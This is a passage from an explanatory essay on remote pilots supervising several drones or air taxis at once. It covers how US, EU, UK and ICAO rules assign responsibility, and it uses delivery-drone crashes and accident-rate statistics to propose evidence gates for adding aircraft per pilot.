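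The Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. But Vasquez had a duty to watch the road and a chance to see the pedestrian, so the argument above would not excuse her. A remote pilot whose employer had said that watching was unnecessary would have a much better defence.

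Elish's idea is a warning about misplaced blame, and it does not show that the operator is always innocent. The chance to know and act gives a reasonable way to sort the cases:

| What went wrong | Who had the chance to know and act | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot dismissed a clear alert while free to deal with it | The remote pilot | The remote pilot |
| An alert expired while the pilot was helping another aircraft | The company, which set the number of aircraft per pilot | The company |
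| The pilot accepted an aircraft with a known, serious fault | The pilot and whoever released the aircraft | Both, and the company if it pressed them |
| The software missed a fault that had appeared in earlier flight records | The company, and the manufacturer if it had the records | The company or the manufacturer |
| The software missed a fault that nobody could have foreseen | Nobody | The company should pay for the damage, but nobody deserves punishment |

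In the last case, the company should pay because it profits from the flights and can insure them, while the people under the flight path can do neither.

### Authority and responsibility

Section 91.3 gives one person both the authority to decide what the aircraft does and the responsibility to answer for the result, but the two can be separated. Frank Flemisch and colleagues argued in *Towards a Dynamic Balance between Humans and Automation* (2012) that they should match, so that people have enough authority to meet their responsibilities and enough ability to use that authority.

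A company can give software the authority to divert an aircraft, but responsibility has to stay with people because software cannot pay damages or lose a licence. The FAA has long treated authority and responsibility separately for small air carriers, which operate under Part 135 of its rules. According to *8900.1 V3C25S1*, draft guidance for FAA inspectors in a 2012 archive, a company may delegate authority over a particular flight to the pilot in command but always keeps overall responsibility for controlling the operation.

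If a remote pilot orders an air taxi to land in a field and the software rejects the command because the field is not on its list of approved sites, whoever wrote that rule has final authority over the decision. Rejecting the command may well be sensible, because a pilot who has only just turned to the problem could choose a field full of people. But the company should then answer for the rejection, particularly since section 91.3 allows the pilot to set rules aside in an emergency. When the C2 link fails, the pilot has no practical authority over the aircraft.

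Airlines already divide responsibility for a flight. According to a 2026 Federal Register document, dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, are jointly responsible with the pilot in command, the captain. A dispatcher can look after many flights because each also has a captain on board. The remote pilot's work is closer to a dispatcher's, but the law gives the remote pilot the captain's responsibility, and there is no captain on board to share it.

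### US law in force

Part 107, the FAA's rules for drones under 55 pounds, applies almost the same wording as section 91.3 to the remote pilot in command. It also requires the pilot to be able to direct the drone well enough to comply with the rules. The regulation reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *107.12 Requirement for a remote pilot certificate with a small UAS rating* lets someone without a drone certificate handle the controls only if a supervising remote pilot can take over immediately.

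Even when the drone flies a fully programmed route, the pilot must still be able to take direct command. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, the pilot needs this ability to exercise responsibility for avoiding collisions. The law is thus consistent with the principle that responsibility requires a chance to act. It is less realistic about whether the pilot will know when to act, because the power to take over immediately is of little use to a pilot who has not noticed the danger.

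Section 107.35 limits each remote pilot to one drone at a time. The FAA can waive this limit, as it has for Wing, but it cannot waive the section that makes the pilot directly responsible for each flight. A pilot with permission to fly ten drones is therefore directly responsible for all ten, even though the pilot's attention is divided among them.

Part 107 waivers don't allow a company to carry other people's goods for payment beyond the pilot's sight, which is why the large delivery services need an air carrier certificate under Part 135. Under that certificate, the company is responsible as well as the pilot. It must control its operations and name the people who may do so, while each flight still has a pilot in command. After an accident, the FAA can therefore examine both the pilot's decisions and the company's, including whether the company kept to the FAA-approved number of drones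 per pilot.

*Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) contrasts the individual waivers of Part 107 with the routine approvals that Part 108 would offer. The current system lets the FAA examine each company's evidence before allowing it to assign more aircraft to each pilot, but it does not change the basic concept of a pilot in command.

### What Part 108 would change

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, covers flights beyond the pilot's sight, at or below 400 feet, by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds including their load. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* does not list passenger transport among the permitted uses, so the supervisor of an air taxi would remain its pilot in command.

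The law firm DLA Piper, in *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), describes the proposal as a "corporate responsibility model". Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) likewise describes a shift from the individual remote pilot to the organisation and its managers. The company would appoint people to two new roles:

- The **operations supervisor** would be responsible for overall safety and security, including compliance with the rules and staff training.
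- **Flight coordinators** would directly oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. They are the closest equivalent to today's remote pilots.

Neither would need a pilot certificate from the FAA. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reason, which is that the pilot's role shrinks as automation does more of the flying.

The proposal's wording puts more responsibility on an individual than these descriptions suggest. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes it as making the operations supervisor "directly responsible", with final authority. The FAA would be applying the language it uses for a pilot in command to a manager who might oversee hundreds of flights a day without commanding any of them.

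The fairness argument against making a remote pilot personally answer for each flight applies even more strongly to the operations supervisor, who would not even receive the alerts. The role makes more sense if the supervisor answers for things a manager can control, such as training, procedures and the number of aircraft per coordinator. Even then, the supervisor needs the power to ground the fleet without being overruled by the chief executive, or the supervisor would be another moral crumple zone.

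The proposal sets no general ratio of drones to coordinators. Pilot Institute says a coordinator could monitor several drones at once, and the FAA says it would judge requests to fly several drones case by case, so the number allowed would depend largely on the evidence the FAA asked for. Low-risk companies could operate with a permit, while larger or riskier ones would need a certificate. The fact sheet lists a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks, among the requirements for certificates but not for permits. A small company could therefore take on responsibility for its flights without the process that would best help it find faults its software had missed.

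Companies would have to record which staff were assigned to each flight, and report events such as losses of control, losses of communication and unplanned landings. The fact sheet does not list records of the alerts a coordinator received or how long the coordinator took to answer them. Operators should keep those too, because without them investigators would struggle to tell whether a coordinator ignored an alert or never received it.

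None of this is in force. Congress required a final rule by 7 December 2026, but *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported the next day that the FAA had missed the date. The rule had been with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews regulations for the White House, since 10 July. The FAA had also missed its deadline for the proposal, by nearly 11 months.

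The final text may differ from the proposal. In January 2026 the FAA asked for more comments on right of way and on the equipment that makes aircraft electronically visible (*Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*). This request does not indicate whether the FAA will change the new roles.

### European and international rules

European law comes closer to requiring active monitoring. Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the European Union's basic aviation law, defines a remote pilot as the person responsible for safely conducting the flight. The definition describes a pilot on the loop, who monitors the aircraft's course when it flies automatically and remains able to change that course at any time.

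The EU's drone rules, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947, also cover "autonomous" operations, in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. The company must then make sure that somebody else is responsible for each of the pilot's usual tasks. A pilot over the loop can intervene but does not continuously monitor the flight, so the rules for neither autonomous operations nor ordinary remote piloting fit well. After an accident, a lawyer could argue that the pilot had neglected a duty to monitor, even if the company's procedures did not require monitoring.

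Despite this uncertainty, European pilots already oversee more than one drone each. PDRA-G01, a ready-made risk assessment published by the EU's aviation regulator, allows only one aircraft at a time, but a company that wants more can submit its own risk assessment to its national authority for approval. Andrew Hately puts the typical European operation at four drones per pilot, which indicates that authorities approve such requests.

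Britain, which inherited much of the EU's system, requires the company to designate a remote pilot for each flight under one of its standard authorisations, according to *UAS operator responsibilities* from the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator. The CAA also requires the company to use drones designed so that a failure will not cause a death or take them outside the planned area. This duty covers faults the pilot never hears about, and it sensibly falls on the company, which chooses the aircraft.

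The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flights, keeps the traditional rule that the pilot in command is responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not" (Annex 2 to its founding convention). A pilot who delegates the flying to automation therefore remains responsible. But ICAO wrote this rule for a pilot with one aircraft, and its *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2015) does not cover operations with several aircraft per control station.

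| Rules | Who is responsible for a flight | Several aircraft per person |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 | The remote pilot in command | Only with a waiver |
| US Part 135, for drone delivery | The pilot in command, with the company responsible for overall control | Only with FAA approval |
| Proposed US Part 108 | The operations supervisor; flight coordinators oversee the aircraft | The FAA decides case by case |
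| EU rules for medium-risk flights | The remote pilot, with the company responsible for procedures and the allocation of tasks | One under PDRA-G01; more if the authority accepts the company's risk assessment |
| ICAO | The pilot in command | Outside the scope of the 2015 manual |

### Moving responsibility to the company

The best reason to make the company responsible is that it controls most of what makes an over-the-loop flight safe. It can compare thousands of flights, notice that one type of battery is wearing out early and change the software for the whole fleet. A pilot who sees one odd battery reading can't do any of this. If the company has to pay for accidents, it also has a reason to keep the number of aircraft per pilot within safe limits.

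Making the company responsible also has a practical advantage. Part 107 holds an individual responsible even when that person is flying for a company, and waivers for company-wide operations must be in one person's name (DRONELIFE, 2025). It makes little sense for permission to run a large delivery service to depend on one employee.

In an October summary of the public comments, DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry groups and many operators objected to Part 108 limiting coordinators to high-level commands given through automated systems. They argued that this would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing services that rely on skilled pilots with direct control. The objection is persuasive for a pilot inspecting a bridge with one drone, who is already watching it closely, but much weaker for a pilot with ten aircraft, who would usually start steering too late.

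DroneUp, a drone company, objects that the title "flight coordinator" is ambiguous and lacks the accountability of established jobs such as chief pilot. It proposes the title "Remote Operational Control Specialist" and more comprehensive training. The training would help, but the new title would do little unless the rules also stated which decisions the coordinator is responsible for.

Daleo reports that two pilots' groups, AOPA and the Air Line Pilots Association, object for a different reason, fearing that Part 108 would increase the risk to crewed aircraft. AOPA particularly opposes requiring some aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. It wants to keep right-of-way rules based on how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre, and to require drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whatever equipment it carries.

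This complaint, like the defence of the remote pilot, rests on the principle that pilots should not answer for what they could not know. A duty to give way to drones too small to see would violate that principle for pilots of crewed aircraft. Supporters of company responsibility who accept the principle for remote pilots should accept it for crewed aircraft pilots too.

Making the company responsible could also weaken a safeguard against unsafe flights. A pilot in command has legal authority that does not come from the employer, and can cite it when refusing an unsafe flight. The FAA can suspend the certificate of a pilot who accepts such a flight, which gives the pilot another reason to refuse. A flight coordinator with no certificate would be less exposed to blame but might also find it harder to resist a manager.

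The final rule could give coordinators an explicit right to refuse an aircraft or pause launches, and protect them from punishment for using it in good faith. Coordinators would then answer for their own decisions, such as dismissing an alert, while the company answered for the automation and staffing. The right would matter most on a stormy evening when a coordinator thought ten aircraft were too many, because the company saves money on every extra aircraft it assigns to a coordinator.

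## How routine operation could earn trust step by step

Companies profit from giving each remote pilot more aircraft, so others have good reason not to take their word that this is safe. The FAA has to decide whether to allow it, air traffic controllers have to work with the aircraft, and people on the ground have to live beneath them. All three need evidence of safety, and the practice can reasonably spread only as fast as that evidence accumulates.

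### What each group could ask for

A remote pilot with calibrated trust relies on the automation more in some situations than in others, but a regulator has to judge thousands of flights before they happen. The regulator could reasonably ask for an estimate of the accident rate, an analysis of how the design can fail, and records of what happened when it failed. It also needs the power to reduce the number of aircraft per pilot if those records show that safety is getting worse.

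Controllers keep aircraft apart by predicting where each will be in the next few minutes, so a low accident rate doesn't help them much if the aircraft behave unpredictably. They could ask for proof that aircraft follow their lost-link procedures, and for data on how long a remote pilot takes to answer the radio in difficult conditions. Basic questions about sharing the airspace are also still open. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report to Congress by the GAO, the US government's audit office, calls for FAA planning to address how drones will communicate with other aircraft and avoid them.

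People under a flight path share the risk without choosing it, and few of them could assess a safety analysis. They can fairly ask how many flights take place, how many end in accidents and who investigates. Even the number of flights is hard to find. In a letter to the FAA about drone delivery, the California Attorney General (2026) noted that the exact number so far had not been disclosed.

### Ladders of stages

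The FAA's concept for urban air taxis begins with a pilot on board. In the midterm stage, a remote pilot can take over that job, still with one pilot per flight. Only the mature stage allows for over-the-loop operation. This order is sensible because operators can show that the C2 link, the control station and the procedures with controllers are reliable while each aircraft still has one pilot's full attention.

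NASA grades the development of the whole air-taxi system on six maturity levels:

| Level | Traffic | Aircraft and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test flights and demonstrations | Prototypes in limited areas |
| 2 | Low density | Certified aircraft with assistive automation, in good weather at the edge of a city |
| 3 | Low density | Flights reach the city centre, with automation that helps assure safety |
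| 4 | Hundreds of flights at once | Automation mostly over the loop; flights in low visibility |
| 5 | Thousands of flights at once | Autonomous aircraft and remote teams sharing fleets; flights in icing |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of flights at once | Improvised landing sites and private ownership |

In December 2026, US air taxis were still at level 1 on NASA's scale, three levels below over-the-loop operation. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that no electric air taxi had earned FAA type certification, the approval of an aircraft's design that level 2 requires.

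NASA's levels combine more traffic, harder weather and more automation at each step, which works as a description of a future industry but would be a poor plan for a single operator. If a company moved into the city centre, started flying in fog and doubled the number of aircraft per pilot in the same month, and exceptions then rose, it could not tell which change was responsible.

NASA's Langley centre has a path for small drones that mainly changes the staffing, from 1:1 to 1:N and then to m:N. At the July 2025 meeting of the m:N Working Group, Michael Politowicz described a forthcoming paper that compares the technology, team structure, communications and contingencies at each step. Other operators could use the paper to prepare for their own review boards. Moving to 1:N adds delays while the pilot is busy, and moving to m:N adds confusion over who is handling an alert. An operator that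 goes straight from 1:1 to m:N has to find both kinds of problem at once.

Other NASA researchers score what the automation itself has to do. Prinzel, Ellis and colleagues, in *Examining the Changing Roles and Responsibilities of Humans*, rate its ability to monitor a flight, assess a problem and mitigate it:

| Human role | Monitor | Assess | Mitigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives alerts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
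| On the loop | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Over the loop | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| None (fully autonomous) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The scores are notional, but they show that automation with a human over the loop has to detect and assess problems as well as a fully autonomous aircraft would. The remote pilot makes up for weaknesses in the automation's response but can do very little about poor detection. An operator therefore needs strong evidence that detection works before telling its pilots to stop watching the aircraft.

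### The FAA's framework of September 2025

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sorts individual tasks, not whole aircraft, into four categories:

- **Assistive** automation helps the pilot, who still performs the task.
- **Supervised** automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and can take over.
- **Alternative** automation needs no monitoring while it operates, but the pilot performs the task in conditions that the automation cannot handle.
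- **Autonomous** automation needs no monitoring, and the pilot has no means of performing the task.

An over-the-loop air taxi would combine several of these. Stabilizing the aircraft would be autonomous, because nobody on the ground can do it. Choosing a landing site could be alternative, because the software normally chooses the site but the remote pilot can choose when the software can't find a good one.

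The framework's requirements are strictest for autonomous tasks. The automation must reliably find and carry out the right behaviour in every possible operating condition, since nobody can step in. Removing the manual controls, as Wisk does, spares the remote pilot a task they would probably do badly, but it means the manufacturer has to prove more.

The FAA also wants one organisation to take responsibility for the whole system, including ground stations and outside services. This matters for over-the-loop operation because a fault in the alert display on the ground can be as dangerous as one in the aircraft. The framework mentions "one pilot to many" operations but gives no test for how many aircraft are acceptable. The FAA also acknowledges that no method exists for deciding which knowledge and skills a pilot of highly automated aircraft no longer needs. It presents the framework as an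 initial step, and for now the framework gives operators a vocabulary and a list of problems more than a standard to meet.

### Cargo before passengers, and open country before cities

The main argument for starting with cargo is the framework's "safety continuum" principle, under which the rigour of the safety evidence should match the risk that is acceptable for the operation.

Suppose an aircraft crashes once in 100,000 flights. If it carries cargo over farmland and one crash in 1,000 hits a person, it injures someone about once in 100 million flights. If the same aircraft carries four passengers and every crash injures all four, it injures four people in every 100,000 flights, or 4,000 times as many. Operators can therefore collect evidence from cargo flights while the aircraft is still much too unreliable for passengers.

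Elroy Air, which makes an uncrewed cargo aircraft, expects its cargo-first approach to open regulatory paths that avoid "the complexities of human passenger flight", according to the press release *Elroy Air Selected to Provide Autonomous Aerial Cargo* (ASDNews, 2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound.

Flying over open country puts fewer people on the ground at risk and makes the pilot's job easier. With less traffic to avoid and more places to land, the aircraft have better safe defaults, and a late answer from the pilot does less harm. For the same reason, a good record over open country provides little evidence about operations over a city, where one closed vertiport can affect a dozen aircraft. An operator needs new evidence for each denser area and should keep the number of aircraft per pilot constant while collecting it.

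Cargo flights do not always stay away from people. Delivery drones are cargo aircraft, and they fly to houses.

### US trial programmes

The FAA's BEYOND programme, which began in October 2020, aims to bring drones into the national airspace under established rules instead of waivers. DroneXL (2026) reports 70,563 flights under eight lead participants in the programme's first phase. More than 48,000 of these went beyond the pilot's sight, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026).

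The same announcement, on 27 August 2026, launched Phase 2, which will add up to eight state, local, tribal or territorial governments. It will cover flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*). The FAA is also interested in larger cargo drones, longer distances and flights above 400 feet.

These totals are good evidence that drones can fly beyond sight in many places, but weak evidence about over-the-loop operation, because they do not separate flights by the number of drones per pilot or count exceptions. Daleo reports that the FAA is changing the programme's performance metrics for Phase 2, which would be a good time to add both figures.

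The eVTOL Integration Pilot Program (eIPP) does similar work for larger aircraft. An eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. State and local governments join with manufacturers and operators to fly real missions before the aircraft have type certification. The government chose eight projects in March 2026, and by December they spanned 28 states, though no operator sold air-taxi tickets that year. The first missions, in July, carried a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore in electric aeroplanes that use a runway.

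AIN describes three manufacturers testing autonomous flight under the programme:

- **Elroy Air** flew its Chaparral cargo aircraft in Louisiana in late August, with nobody on board. The FAA (2026) called this the programme's first test flight of a remotely piloted aircraft.
- **Reliable Robotics** flew an automated Cessna Caravan at Albuquerque with a remote pilot in California and a safety pilot on board.
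- **Joby** sent an autonomous Caravan from coast to coast while an operator on the ground monitored it. Joby says that the safety pilot made no control inputs on the eastbound crossing.

These tests concern the step from an onboard pilot to a remote one, and two of the three aircraft still carried a pilot in case something went wrong. They provide little evidence for the later step of having one remote pilot handle several aircraft.

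### The delivery-drone record

Delivery drones have flown far more than air taxis, and several have crashed on commercial flights. In the best-documented case, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed at Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. The factual report is available on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the safety board's findings.

Amazon's ground crew scanned the rooftops for obstacles at 6:58 that morning and found none. Between 7:30 and 8:00, workers put up a mobile crane. Its operator later estimated that it reached 197 feet, and the drones' planned route was at about 200 feet. Amazon normally made its next scan around midday. At 9:49 a drone hit the crane. A second drone left the delivery centre at 9:56 and hit the same crane at 9:58. Nobody was hurt.

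A new obstacle could therefore stand for about four hours before anyone at Amazon looked for it. More frequent scans might have prevented both collisions. A rule could have prevented the second collision: if a drone disappears unexpectedly, the system pauses launches along that route until somebody knows why. The rule is a safe default for the whole fleet and works even if the remote pilot is busy.

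On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an overhead internet cable just after completing a delivery in Waco, Texas. Amazon said this triggered a "safe contingent landing", an automatic descent for unexpected situations (Fox Business, *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*). The FAA investigated, but the NTSB chose not to (FLYING Magazine, *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*). Another Amazon drone struck an apartment building in Richardson, Texas (AeroXplorer, *Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone Strikes Richardson Texas Apartment Building*).

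On 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone taking off in Huntington Woods, Michigan, hit a fibre-optic cable and a garage, then became tangled in power lines. Gil (2026) reported in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* that the FAA was investigating and that the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate.

The Waco and Michigan accidents both involved a thin cable and a drone near the ground. Investigators have not established the cause in Michigan, so the resemblance may be superficial. If the causes were similar, the Waco accident revealed the danger a year earlier and did almost no harm, which makes the record of it especially valuable. An operator that counts only injuries would have recorded Waco as a success because the default response worked.

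All these accidents involved Amazon's drone, so they are weak evidence about Wing or Zipline. The public also cannot calculate a reliable collision rate from them without knowing how many flights Amazon made in that time. Five drones hit something in the four accidents, which would be one collision per 20,000 flights if Amazon made 100,000 flights, or one per 200,000 if it made a million.

### What accident-free hours can show

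Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate of λ per flight hour, the chance of having none in n hours is

e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the true rate were any higher than this, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing an accident by now.

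If the target for air taxis is at most one fatal accident per ten million flight hours, showing by experience alone that they meet it would take 30 million hours without a fatal accident. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would need 150 years. One fatal accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, or 237 years.

The trial programmes fall far short of this. If BEYOND's 48,000 flights beyond visual line of sight lasted 20 minutes each, they total 16,000 hours. Even with no accidents, they could show only that the accident rate was below about one per 5,300 hours. If Joby's eastbound crossing took 15 hours, it shows that the aircraft needs safety pilot input less than once every five hours.

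Delivery drones could reach 30 million hours much sooner. At 20 minutes a delivery, Amazon would get there in just over two months if it met its goal of 500 million deliveries a year by 2030. Zipline would need nearly two years at its proposed ceiling of 130,000 deliveries a day. The statistical limit is therefore mostly a problem for air taxis and for drone services that are still small.

The calculation also assumes a constant accident rate. A company that flies 30 million hours with three aircraft per pilot learns the accident rate at that ratio, but the rate may be higher with ten.

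### Filling the gap

An operator can learn more from the same number of flights by dividing the accident rate into parts:

accident rate = e × p × d + u

Here e is the number of exceptions per flight hour, p is the chance that the pilot does not answer in time, and d is the chance that the aircraft's default action then fails. The last term, u, covers accidents in which the default action never starts because the automation did not detect the problem or the pilot sent a wrong command.

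Suppose an exception occurs once per 1,000 hours, the pilot answers late in one of 100 exceptions (p), and the default fails one time in 100 (d). The first part of the formula then gives one accident per ten million hours. About 300 trials with no late answers would show that p is below one in 100, and another 300 with no failed defaults would show the same for d. For this part of the risk, a few hundred hours in a simulator can replace 30 million hours of flight. But multiplying p by d assumes that late answers and failed defaults are unrelated, and a storm can cause both, so designers need to test the defaults in the same bad conditions that keep pilots busy.

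The term u is much harder to estimate, and no single method is enough.

Tests and simulation can combine problems that rarely occur together. In an Amazon flight test in February 2025, employees put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and struck the cart. After coming to rest, it rose again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed, according to the NTSB (2025). Amazon reported no mechanical failure beforehand. Avoiding traffic and landing were both familiar tasks, but the trouble came from doing them at the same time. Thousands of ordinary deliveries might never have produced this combination. However, a test can include only problems that somebody has thought of, and nobody at Tolleson was testing whether drones would avoid cranes.

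**Analysis of the design** traces how each failure could lead to harm, including failures too rare to appear in any trial. The FAA's framework warns that traditional methods don't consider the range of pilot behavior. For over-the-loop operation, the analysis should therefore include a pilot who is busy, one who accepts every proposal and one who selects the wrong aircraft.

**Monitoring in flight** can find problems that the analysis missed. Prinzel and colleagues describe an "in-time" safety system that manages known risks within moments, looks for unknown ones and quickly passes any patterns it finds to the designers. For example, software could compare predicted and actual battery use on every flight. A small, steady difference might reveal a fault long before any aircraft ran low on power.

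**Records of interventions and near misses** provide data sooner because these events are more common than accidents. If there were 100 near misses for each accident, an operator could test the corresponding near-miss rate in 300,000 hours, or 18 months for the fleet of 100 air taxis. But that ratio would be a guess for a new kind of aircraft, and better automation could change it by preventing mild cases but not severe ones.

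### Gates for each step

An operator could use these records to decide when to give its pilots more aircraft. The table lists a proposed gate for each measure, but the thresholds are only illustrative.

| Measure | Gate before adding aircraft | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions per flight hour | Even in the busiest hour, the larger fleet would leave half of the pilot's time free | Less sensitive alerts lower the number without making flights safer |
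| Share settled by default | The share is not rising, and every default ended safely | A low share may mean that pilots approve proposals without reading them |
| Response time | At least 99% of answers arrive before their deadline | A good average can hide a surge |
| Missed alerts | Pilots miss at most one in 100 inserted drills | Pilots may learn to recognise drills |

Passing the 99% gate requires about 300 consecutive exceptions with no late answer. Suppose an air-taxi company has 20 pilots, each overseeing 42 flights per shift, and one flight in 1,000 produces an exception. Collecting 300 exceptions would take nearly a year. If each pilot also handled one drill per shift, collecting 300 drills would take 15 days. Drills can therefore supply most of the evidence about pilots, but evidence about the automation and its defaults still has to come from tests and real flights.

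The gates should cover steps back as well as steps forward. If late answers become more common after a company moves from five aircraft per pilot to ten, it should go back to five without waiting for an accident.

### Trying the gates on real cases

Waymo's driverless cars would probably have passed all four gates on the morning of the San Francisco power cut, because the gates measure performance on ordinary days. Before adding aircraft, an operator should also rehearse a surge in requests for help and count how many aircraft get an answer or a safe default in time.

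If no alert warned of the crane before the Tolleson collisions, counts of exceptions, late answers and missed alerts would not include them. A fifth gate should therefore require the operator, before adding aircraft, to fix the cause of any collision or close call that happened without a prior alert.

A falling number of interventions is also a poor reason to move from on-the-loop to over-the-loop operation, because pilots may just be noticing fewer problems. Suppose pilots who are supposed to watch their flights step in without an alert 20 times in one month and 12 times the next, with the same number of flights. The company also inserts simulated aircraft that drift off course without an alert, and pilots notice 95% of them in the first month but only 57% in the second. Dividing the interventions by these shares gives about 21 real problems in each month. By this estimate, the automation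 has not improved, and pilots missed about nine problems in the second month, compared with one in the first. The estimate is rough because simulated problems may be easier or harder to notice than real ones.

### Evidence that expires or does not transfer

A software update can make a long safety record much less informative. On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed minutes apart during test flights in Oregon. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that an update had made the drones vulnerable to rain. Because of faulty altitude readings, their software registered a landing and stopped the propellers more than 200 feet up. Any safe flights the earlier software had made in rain were no longer evidence that the updated drones could fly safely in it.

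Starting over after every update would discourage companies from fixing faults. A reasonable compromise is to install the update on a small part of the fleet first. If the update causes a crash on one flight in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 flights has a 26% chance of including at least one such crash, and a trial of 30,000 has a 95% chance. The conditions matter as much as the number of flights, since 30,000 flights in dry weather would not show whether the update is safe in rain. Until the new version has flown in the full range of weather, each pilot should supervise fewer of the updated aircraft at once.

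Evidence about small drones also transfers poorly to air taxis. A delivery drone carries nobody and can come down in many more places, and its operator seldom talks to air traffic controllers. Its safety record is almost no guide to the reliability of an air taxi's motors, the safety of an air taxi's approach to a busy vertiport or the judgement of a pilot responsible for passengers. Some control-room lessons carry over, such as how quickly people respond to rare alerts and how to divide those alerts among colleagues.

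The cargo aircraft in the eIPP are a better intermediate step. A Caravan flies at similar heights to an air taxi, or higher, and has to fit in with air traffic control. Regular remotely piloted cargo flights could test the C2 link and coordination with controllers on a realistic scale, but they couldn't test vertical landing because the Caravan needs a runway.

### Going faster, or more slowly

People who want faster growth can argue that evidence comes only from flying. If the FAA demanded 30 million safe hours before allowing air taxis, nobody could collect them. Waiting also has risks, because a parcel that does not go by drone may go by van, and vans can hit people. Small drones also let companies discover their mistakes when the usual result is a damaged garage. This view has support inside and outside the industry. In July 2026 Chris Rocheleau, the departing deputy head of the FAA,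 told a drone-industry meeting about pressure on the agency to embrace "more risk" (Daleo, 2026, *Departing FAA Leader Says Agency Is Being ‘Nudged’ to Embrace Risk*).

The argument for caution is that a large fleet repeats its mistakes quickly. The second drone at Tolleson hit the crane nine minutes after the first, and the two drones in Oregon fell within minutes of each other. Delivery companies are expanding before Part 108 is final, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*. A regulator will find it much harder to limit a company to five aircraft per pilot once the company has based its prices and staffing on ten.

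Both sides can get much of what they want if companies add flights before they add aircraft per pilot. The added flights produce more evidence, which stays relevant because the number of aircraft per pilot hasn't changed. The delay would cost drone companies fairly little. On the earlier wage estimate, staying at ten drones per pilot instead of moving to twenty costs about a dollar per delivery.

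Keeping one pilot per aircraft for the first year or two would cost air-taxi companies more. At the same wage, a half-hour flight with its own remote pilot costs about $29, or $7 for each of four passengers. With three aircraft per pilot, the cost per passenger falls to about $2.40. The wait would add nearly $5 to each fare, and more if pilots wait between flights or some seats are empty. Passengers on a new service might well accept that. A regulator could also shorten the wait for companies that publish data the public now lacks on their flights, exceptions, late answers and accidents.
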